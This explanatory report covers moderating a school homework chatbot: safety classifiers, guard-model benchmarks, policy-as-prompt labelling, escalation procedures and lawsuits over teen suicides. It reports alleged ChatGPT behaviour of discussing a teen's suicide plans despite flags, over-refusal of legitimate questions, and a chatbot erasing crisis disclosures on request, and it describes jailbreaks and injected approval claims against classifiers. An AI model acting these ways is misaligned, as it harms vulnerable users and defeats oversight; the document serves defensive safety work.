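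In automated tests on chemical weapons, the improved classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so it would affect chemistry students more than most other users.

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system a year later. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, which found more of the disguised violations but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheap check in front of it. In the final version, a probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores,

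$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

and refuses if the result is too high. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore costs a little computing time and doesn't interrupt the user.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% |
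| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running the model. It also describes their 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% is the share of real traffic that the classifiers flagged, correctly or not, during a month when they scored traffic without blocking any of it.

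These results show that a classifier can use little compute, rarely interrupt users and greatly reduce harmful answers, at least when a well-funded developer builds it for a narrow subject. The homework company can't download that classifier, which covers weapons rather than self-harm or sexual content. The company can copy parts of the approach, such as writing down what is allowed as carefully as what is banned, or running a small classifier first and a slower guard model only on what it flags. People who disguise their requests can still sometimes get past even the best of these systems.

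### How guard models compare

TRACE is useful because its developers, researchers at a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, weren't promoting a guard model of their own. The test contains ordinary prompts from real conversations and harmful ones, many of them disguised. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the 18 models tested, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Guard model | Prompts, English | Prompts, Chinese | Answers, English | Answers, Chinese |
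|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91 | 93 | 83 | 88 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 87 | 91 | 85 | 89 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87 | 92 | 82 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86 | 90 | 80 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73 | 73 | 65 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 69 | 57 | 64 | 60 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59 | 64 | 55 | 68 |

Newer or larger models aren't reliably better. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the smaller Llama Guard 3 in every column. All but one of the 18 models scored higher on Chinese than on English for both prompts and answers, but this may be due more to the test than to the languages. Three language models from Chinese developers supplied most of the labels by majority vote. One of the three was a Qwen model, and its votes could also have favoured Qwen3Guard.

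An F1 score doesn't show whether a model tends to flag safe content or miss violations. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, mostly flagged too much, while Llama Guard 3 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly missed violations. PolyGuard was unusually balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of violations and wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe prompts. At those rates, if one message in 1,000 were a violation, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct.

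However, the company can't assume that its own false-alarm rate would be that high. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged about 0.06% of questions from five collections of harmless text. In the Polish comparison, the same model's false alarms made up 9.3% of all prompts. Because these results differ so much, only a rate measured on pupils' own messages would be useful for planning.

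Safety classifiers have the most trouble with harmless questions on sensitive subjects. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The report's own guard model flagged 9.8%, which still means blocking about one such question in ten. Its developers chose the test, so its lead may not hold on others.

Guard models built on language models can still react to individual words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which also promotes a rival model, tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's error rate rose from zero to 3.5%, but that was only four prompts.

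Training data can reduce this effect. Qwen3Guard's developers paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This teaches the model that "make" is harmless, but doesn't help with a history question about the atomic bomb. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight input classifier trained on harmless examples that keep the topic and alarming vocabulary of harmful ones and change only the user's purpose. In its developers' tests, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

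### Who gets wrongly blocked

False alarms most affect people with a good reason to discuss dangerous things. *HaloGuard 1.0* mentions teachers, journalists, historians and people supporting victims. In the homework product, false alarms would affect a pupil studying the Rwandan genocide, or one who is embarrassed to ask an adult about contraception. A pupil describing her own abuse could use many of the words found in a forbidden story. If the chatbot answers her with a warning about inappropriate content, she may not tell anyone else.

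A writer's dialect can also affect whether a classifier flags a message. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it didn't mention race. It also reports that this dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections. A model that has seen so few examples may mistake friendly or ordinary expressions for hostile ones. The homework company should therefore include messages with its pupils' own slang and spelling when it tests a classifier.

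A safety classifier may perform poorly even in a language it officially supports. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages account for 94% of its training examples, and Polish isn't one of them. That may help explain why its smallest version wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts. Developers often fill such gaps with machine translation, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabelSafe* that this loses local expressions and meanings. They instead wrote test material directly in each of 13 language settings, using rules from 17 regional regulatory sources.

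Classifiers can also miss unsafe prompts in languages they handle poorly. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma on prompts asking for misinformation. The classifier labelled 6% of them unsafe in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The low English figure suggests that the main problem was the type of content, since ShieldGemma probably wasn't built to detect misinformation. A deployer who saw no flags in Igbo could easily conclude that Igbo speakers weren't asking for misinformation.

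### A bought classifier is not a policy

A classifier's built-in categories and definitions are somebody else's moderation policy, though a company using the classifier can easily mistake them for its own. Comparing the homework rules with Qwen3Guard's categories shows where the two policies differ.

| Homework policy | Nearest Qwen3Guard category | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sexual content, allow questions about contraception | Sexual content, including sexual "references" | May flag health questions |
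| Ban instructions for self-harm | Suicide and self-harm, including methods | Good match |
| Support a suicidal pupil and alert an adult | Suicide and self-harm, defined by encouragement and methods | May pass a pupil's disclosure as safe |
| Allow history, including genocide | Violence, including "depictions of violence" | May flag essays and sources |
| No rule | Copyright violation | May flag long quotations from a set text |

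The third row is the most serious. "I don't want to be here any more" doesn't encourage suicide or describe a method, so a classifier could apply the definition correctly and still label the message safe. Bielik Guard's developers say people who express thoughts of self-harm need support, and they designed the system to offer helpline details instead of simply blocking. But they define the category as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

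Two cases with the same text can differ in context. A classifier can't account for a pupil being 13, or for her teacher having set an essay on Juliet's death, unless the software gives it those facts. Even then, it may not have learned how to use them.

Test scores also depend on whose policy supplied the labels. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on one set of English prompts, but 69 and 83 on another. Its developers report an average of 90 across seven sets by choosing the better mode for each. A deployer has to pick one mode without knowing the right answers in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86. Similarly, Islam and Surdeanu's largest classifier, when trained on one collection of prompts, scored 88 on new prompts from that collection, 79 on a second and 70 on a third.

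The "controversial" label doesn't solve this. Qwen3Guard's developers trained stricter and more permissive models and applied the label to texts that the models classified differently, so it doesn't necessarily mark questions on which policies differ. The company's policy may allow a question about contraception whether or not those models classified it the same way.

A classifier that checks both questions and answers, can block them, and logs its scores meets three of the four tests of a control. It meets the fourth, applying the deployer's own policy, only if the deployer sets it up to do so. The deployer should decide which category, if any, covers each of its rules and what score should trigger an action. For rules that no category covers, it could train a small classifier on its own examples or use a model that reads the deployer's written policy along with each message.

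## Can a language model enforce a moderation policy written in plain words?

No ready-made classifier is likely to match a policy that allows questions about contraception and also requires help for a pupil who hints at suicide. The homework company could train its own, but it would need thousands of labelled examples. Since October 2025 it could instead use one of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which label a piece of text according to a written policy supplied with it. Researchers call this approach policy-as-prompt.

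### A model that labels instead of answering

An ordinary safety classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy behind them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the policy with every check, putting it in the system message and the text to be labelled in the user message. That text can be a pupil's message, the tutor's answer or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning about which rules apply, then gives a label in a separate channel. Another program, such as the gateway, acts on the label.

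The models are an open-weight version of an approach OpenAI developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its labels matched the correct judgements of human experts.

The company could put the sentence "Do not describe methods of suicide" in both the tutor's system prompt and a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. In the tutor, this rule competes with the pupil's request and everything else in the conversation, and the tutor produces only an answer. The safeguard model's only task is to choose a label from a short list, so the gateway can withhold any answer labeled "violation". The company can also count the labels and, before it changes the policy, run a thousand saved conversations through the old and new versions to see which labels change.

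The safeguard model still has to follow instructions, and a pupil's message might include some of its own, such as a claim that a teacher has already approved the request. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which user messages are written to make the models break a rule in the system message. The larger safeguard model kept to the rule 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The smaller one kept to it 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its original model. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the rates may differ when the models label content.

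### How accurate the labels are

OpenAI compared the models on a private test and two public ones.

| Model | Right under every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
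| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the private test, each model received several policies along with each text. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the labels under all of the policies were right. A score of 46.3% therefore doesn't mean that most individual labels were wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time:

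$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. With five policies, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each, and with ten, about 93%. The homework company can't calculate its own policy's error rate from this score, but it can use the column to compare models. The extra training in labelling added nearly 14 points to the larger gpt-oss model's score. It also brought the smaller model level with gpt-5-thinking, which surprised OpenAI given the difference in size.

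The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine precision $p$ (the share of flags that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of violations caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

A model that catches 80% of violations, with 80% of its flags correct, gets the same 80% score as one that catches 90% with 72% of its flags correct. A school might strongly prefer the second for suicide risk. On these public sets, the ordinary gpt-oss models came within about four points of the safeguard models, so a company that already runs gpt-oss could try it as a labeller before installing anything else.

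### Cost, delay and trained rivals

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A conventional classifier may be the better choice for explicit sexual content, which many developers have collected examples of. A model that works from a written policy is more useful for rules that a deployer shares with few others or expects to revise.

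Reasoning before every label also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers set to catch nearly everything relevant to a subject such as self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then examines only what they select. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the result, and OpenAI can still step in if it detects unsafe content.

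The homework company could use the same methods, with some care. If the first classifier gives "I don't want to be here any more" a low score, the message never reaches the model that could have interpreted it. A product with modest traffic may be able to send every pupil's message to the safeguard model instead. Checking after the reply has gone out works for deciding whether to alert an adult, since a ten-second delay matters little there, but it is too late to stop a pupil from reading a description of a suicide method.

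### Writing a policy that can be tested

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The examples should include both violations and acceptable content, all close to the boundary between the two. The policy should also state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and that ambiguous cases go to a person.

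The homework company's policy for detecting pupils at risk might read:

> **Instructions.** Label the pupil's latest message, using the earlier conversation as context. Return only R0, R1 or R2. **Definitions.** "Self-harm" means hurting oneself on purpose. "Someone real" means the pupil or a person the pupil knows, not a fictional character or historical figure. **R2, risk.** The message indicates that someone real wants to die, is considering suicide, or is self-harming or planning to. **R1, unclear.** The message could mean that someone real wants to die, but it could also mean something harmless, and the conversation does not make clear which. A person will review it. **R0, no sign of risk.** This label covers everything else, including questions about literature, history or health, and obvious exaggeration about schoolwork. **Precedence.** If more than one label fits, return the one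 with the highest number. **Examples.** "My friend showed me where she cuts herself": R2. "My essay is due tomorrow and I don't want to be here any more": R1. "This essay is killing me": R0. "Why does Juliet kill herself?": R0. Return only R0, R1 or R2.

A less careful author might have replaced the three criteria with "Flag the message if the pupil generally seems to be at risk." Two sensible people could apply that clause very differently:

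| Message | Someone looking for a stated intention | Someone looking for any distress | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My essay is due tomorrow and I don't want to be here any more" | No flag | Flag | R1 |
| "My friend showed me where she cuts herself" | No flag, because the pupil isn't the one at risk | Flag | R2 |
| "I failed my mock exam and I've been crying all day" | No flag | Flag | R0 |
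| "Why does Juliet kill herself?" | No flag | No flag | R0 |

A model could also adopt either interpretation, or switch between them from message to message, and the company would have no basis for calling any of the labels wrong. The word "generally" adds to the ambiguity by allowing unspecified exceptions. ROOST and OpenAI advise against using "generally" and "usually".

The longer policy also makes disagreements easier to resolve. A teacher might object that a pupil who has been crying all day needs attention. The company can then decide whether to add a rule about distress, and add the message to its examples. Before testing the model, the company could have two employees label the same 50 messages separately. The policy's wording probably needs work wherever their labels differ.

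ROOST and OpenAI report that gpt-oss-safeguard can produce reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens is best. The policy above leaves room for more examples. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy, so the company should try checking for sexual content and self-harm instructions in separate prompts.

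OpenAI also publishes ready-made policies for products used by teenagers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects, including graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. The policy on dangerous challenges includes borderline examples. It allows a user to ask "Where can I buy Benadryl?", about a common allergy medicine, but not if the user wants it for a viral challenge.

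These policies need editing before use. None of the six is specifically about suicide or self-harm, so the homework company would still have to write the policy it needs most. The dangerous-challenges policy is much longer than the recommended 600 tokens. It also specifies the labels "VALID" and "INVALID" in one place and four different codes in another, which could cause errors in a program that expects one format. OpenAI describes the set as a starting point and encourages deployers to adapt it.

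### Exceptions and long policies

Clear wording doesn't guarantee that a model will combine the rules correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The first policy had about 16 rules that a model could apply independently of one another. The second added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The third expressed similar rules in invented terms, so models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of safety. A model passed only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

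| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The larger safeguard model almost never got the whole answer right once the policy had exceptions. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant context for it. It could often judge individual rules, so its main difficulty was working through the whole policy. The drawback of checking rules separately is that a policy with 29 rules requires 29 checks.

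This test is much harder than applying the homework policy, which only requires choosing one of three labels. The conversations broke five to seven rules each on average, and missing any of them counted as a failure. Language models wrote the test material and set the reference answers by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they sampled, but even one wrong reference answer would make a correct model fail that conversation.

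Two kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues found are still relevant to a school. Models sometimes matched a keyword without checking who held the view, and treated something the chatbot had only reported, or even denied, as something it endorsed. A model making this error could flag a history answer that quotes Nazi propaganda in order to explain it. Models also often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to meet its condition, ignoring context that showed the exception didn't apply. The company should include both kinds of case in its test conversations.

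### What happens on social networks

Much of the research on policy-as-prompt concerns what people post online. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then gave several general-purpose models Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words. Among 1,000 posts chosen at random, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of violations, and 55% of its flags were right, for an F1 score of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation system caught only 12% of violations, but all of its flags were right, for an F1 score of 0.22.

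A platform might still prefer the system with the lower score. Nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, and a platform that removes posts automatically might accept more missed violations in exchange for fewer mistaken removals. The comparison is also based on few violations, because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the policy. The researchers supplied the reference labels themselves, without professional moderators.

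Detailed rules helped every model tested. Rules that stated each category's scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25% compared with short definitions. The homework company should therefore keep its exception for factual health questions, even though models sometimes misapply exceptions. Without it, the model would probably flag too many of those questions.

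Specialised guard models did worse with the same policy. Llama Guard 4, which has fixed categories, improved from 0.14 to 0.24 on the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, but the general-purpose model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept new policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were right. The test didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which handles only text, and many of the posts contained images. Still, a model advertised for custom policies won't necessarily beat a general-purpose one.

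### Small changes in wording

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested how much the presentation of a policy matters, using 2,115 playlist requests on a music platform. They rewrote the policy several ways while keeping its meaning nearly the same, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the requests into categories. Accuracy was highest with headings and bullet points and lowest with wordy descriptions. But average accuracy rose when the researchers added new facts and examples rather than more words for the same rules.

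The model was almost equally accurate with two of the versions, one with altered punctuation (78.90%) and one with shorter phrasing (78.97%), but it labelled some requests differently under the two. So if the homework company tidied up its policy, the model could start flagging different pupils even though its overall accuracy stayed the same. To detect this, the company would need to compare the labels message by message.

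*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by comparing each new text with stored, labelled cases. Every case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and the platform changes its policy by relabelling the cases. The decision then doesn't depend on the policy's wording, but the platform needs a good collection of cases.

Majumdar and colleagues tried a simpler use of past decisions, adding ten typical examples of each category to the prompt. Gemini scored 0.59 this way, almost the same as with the full written policy. But the examples made one open-weight model about 6.5 times slower, partly because they included images. When they instead chose the examples most similar to each post, the models flagged too many posts.

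### Disagreement among people

A model's agreement with human moderators is hard to interpret without knowing how well the moderators agree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. When two members of Majumdar's team labelled the Bluesky posts independently, their kappa was 0.81, which is high. But when two members judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, kappa was only 0.27.

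The models tended to cite different parts of the policy in these cases. On posts that might be rude, one cited the definition of rudeness while the other cited the exceptions. The policy allowed both readings, and a better model wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The homework company could resolve it by adding a rule or sending such cases to a person.

Some judgements also depend on facts that aren't in the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves with affection or pride. The annotators belonged to those groups and judged each post assuming that its writer did too. Agreement between the systems and the annotators' majority ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.30, and was lowest for a slur used against Black people.

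Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma became less likely to flag either kind of post, so it was more likely to miss real abuse. Its F1 score still rose from 0.45 to 0.64 because it had been flagging too many friendly posts, but it was no better at telling the two kinds apart. Similarly, if the company added a sentence allowing pupils to joke about their own identity, and complaints fell, it would also need to check whether the school's tutor had begun to let bullying through.

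In this study, a platform using the guard models Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard could not correct failures through the prompt. Chance and Chang conclude that a written policy makes failures easier to correct, but that definitions alone don't supply the judgement needed to correct them.

### What the written reasons are worth

Supporters of policy-as-prompt value the record it leaves. ROOST and OpenAI suggest asking the model for the number of the rule it applied and a one- or two-sentence explanation. ROOST's moderation software, Osprey, can store these with the label. If a school asked why the tutor refused a question about contraception, the company could tell the school which rule the model cited and check whether that rule was badly worded.

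But the explanation a model gives may not describe how it reached its decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. In Chance and Chang's study, the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose, so an explanation can sound faithful to the policy even when the label is wrong.

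Palla and colleagues point out that a wrong decision may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. They recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. If the homework company logs both the policy version and the model version, it can investigate a teacher's complaint by rerunning the message with only one of them changed. It should repeat the test a few times in case the label varies by chance.

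Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that none of this is a guarantee. In their view, a platform should test how changes to its prompts affect the results, and it should let people appeal. They also think models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. They are writing about online communities, where moderators discuss hard cases and the rules evolve through those discussions.

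A homework chatbot can't wait for a person to approve every reply, so the safeguard model has to be able to block an answer on its own. The company can still let pupils and teachers challenge the model's decisions, and have a member of staff respond. Each successful challenge also gives the company a correctly labelled message for testing the next version of the policy.

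## What has to happen after content is flagged?

A flag only records that a check found something. If the homework company only logged its safeguard model's labels, the model could correctly label every message from a suicidal pupil while the tutor kept explaining Act 5. The parents of a California teenager accuse OpenAI of a failure much like this.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that had begun with schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and told him about methods. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week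 in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that ChatGPT kept discussing his plans with him throughout this period.

If those figures are right, a more accurate classifier would have made little difference, because the parents describe messages that received high scores but led to no action. OpenAI has admitted to a different problem, which is that some messages were underestimated.

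These remain allegations. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, because product liability law doesn't cover services. In a similar case against Character AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in late 2026 the families still didn't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

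### Choosing an action

The homework company has to decide in advance what will happen after each kind of flag. Its options differ in how fast they are, how much harm they do when the flag is wrong, and who learns what the pupil wrote.

| Action | Suits | Delay | Cost of a wrong flag | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Explicit sexual content | Almost none | Pupil loses a legitimate answer | No one else reads the message |
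| Replace with a fixed message | Bans that need explaining | Almost none | Stock reply to a fair question | No one else reads the message |
| Regenerate the answer | Bad answer to a fair question | Time to write a second answer | Slower, perhaps blander answer | No one else reads the message |
| Route to a more careful model | Ambiguous or sensitive conversations | Seconds | Slower, dearer answer | A second provider may receive the chat |
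| Show crisis resources | Any sign of suicidal thoughts | Almost none | Small, but repetition teaches pupils to ignore them | Pupil chooses whether to call |
| Alert a trained reviewer | Unclear risk | Minutes to hours | Staff time | A stranger reads the chat |
| Alert a parent or the school | Likely risk to a real person | Minutes to hours | Distress, lost trust, possible danger at home | Someone the pupil knows learns of it |
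| Limit or close the account | Repeated deliberate misuse | Little, once someone decides | Pupil loses the tutor | Requires a history of the account |
| Report to an authority | Immediate danger or serious crime | Depends on the authority | Police or social workers may question a family | Name and chat leave the company |

Blocking is appropriate for an erotic story but not for a message from a suicidal pupil, and closing that pupil's account would be even worse. Regenerating the answer is appropriate when the pupil asked something reasonable but the tutor's answer broke the policy. The gateway should check the new answer too, and send a fixed message if it also fails. None of this works if the product streams answers before the check has finished.

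One flag can lead to several actions. A sign of suicidal thoughts might trigger a supportive reply, a helpline panel and an alert to a reviewer. The reply and the panel don't have to wait for the alert.

### From a flag to a phone call

Suppose the pupil writes at 9.40 p.m. that her essay is due tomorrow and she doesn't want to be here any more. The company's written policy classes this message as R1, the label for unclear cases. A workable procedure might run as follows.

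1. The safeguard model labels the message R1. The company's policy owner answers for the wording of the policy and for testing the labels.
2. The gateway puts the message in a review queue, tells the tutor to set the homework aside, and displays Samaritans' details. The company's engineers answer for this, and for a backup alarm in case the queue fails.
3. The tutor replies warmly and asks whether she is safe. Her answer will help the reviewer, so the reply needs to contain that question.
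4. A trained reviewer at the company reads the message and the conversation around it, within 15 minutes. If she has explained that she is only sick of school, the reviewer closes the alert and records why. If she has confirmed the risk or stopped replying, the reviewer treats it as real.
5. The reviewer phones the school's safeguarding lead, then a deputy, until somebody answers. The company is responsible for reaching a person, and the school for having one available.
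6. The safeguarding lead decides whether to speak to the pupil, contact a parent or call the emergency services. If the danger is immediate and nobody at the school answers, the reviewer makes the emergency call.
7. The lead confirms that she has taken over, and the company records the time of each step.

A message labelled R2, which indicates a clear risk, should go to the lead at once, while the reviewer is still reading.

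Steps 4 and 5 are the expensive ones. Pupils do homework in the evening, when schools are closed. If the company only sends an email, more than ten hours will have passed by the time the lead opens it at eight the next morning. A small company that can't pay reviewers to work overnight should agree out-of-hours cover with each school before launch, and the tutor should tell the pupil plainly that no one at school will see her message until morning.

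### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI runs a similar procedure on a far larger scale. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, eating disorders. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified, and that the company aims to notify the parent within an hour of the message (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

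Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, tested the alerts after OpenAI launched a version of the product for teenagers in August. Its Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new free accounts with ages set in the teens and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then played four characters in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

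The institute received four alerts elsewhere in its testing, which covered more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour. None of the alerts after the launch gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a week old.

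OpenAI rejected the findings, saying in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and it updated a help page to include this. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It had also confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teenage features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

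The institute doesn't report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, so it's unclear how much OpenAI's objection matters. Even if the objection explains most of the missing alerts, parents didn't know there was a gap in protection. A mother who linked the accounts because she was worried that evening would have had no protection until later that night.

The institute also concludes more broadly that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but the evidence for this is thinner. All four alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations about crises, but those accounts were also paid and had older links to a parent. An OpenAI employee could also have read a flagged conversation and decided against an alert. Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations without OpenAI's records.

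The chatbot's own replies were a separate test. Three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of the institute's prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to those prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
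| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Among replies about suicide and self-harm, 77% named a hotline after the launch, down from 88% before it. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and the chatbot generally refused to give methods. But it also supplied crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that needed none, and a teenager who sees a helpline under every answer may stop noticing it. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the decline. The institute didn't measure how well its scorers agreed. It also isn't neutral and has conflicting interests, since the OpenAI Foundation partly funds it and Common Sense Media sponsored a law that regulates these products.

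### Patterns across an account

Some risks appear only when someone compares messages over time. A pupil might write one ambiguous remark in September and four more in a week in November. A check that examines each message alone would give the fifth remark the same label as the first. The homework company could add a rule that sends an account to a reviewer after three R1 labels in seven days. Such a rule would detect a change like the rise to 20 flags a week alleged in the Raine complaint.

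A moderation system should never require a history of warning signs before acting on a severe message, because a pupil's first disclosure may also be the clearest. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that for nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. His parents allege that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, that OpenAI alerted nobody, and that he died 23 days later. According to the reporting so far, no court has tested their account.

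Account-level signals can also fail to change how the system treats an account. OpenAI predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as topics and times of use. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing as children in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but the system never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

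In another test, a supposed teenager described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT reported that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. The homework company should keep its safety records separate from any memory the tutor can edit, so that a frightened pupil can't erase the record of warning signs by asking the tutor to forget them.

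If the company hosts gpt-oss itself, OpenAI never receives the conversations, so its reviewers, alerts and account suspensions don't cover that product. If the company uses a hosted model, the host usually deals with the company's account and may not know which pupil wrote a message, so it could cut off the whole company but couldn't contact the pupil's school.

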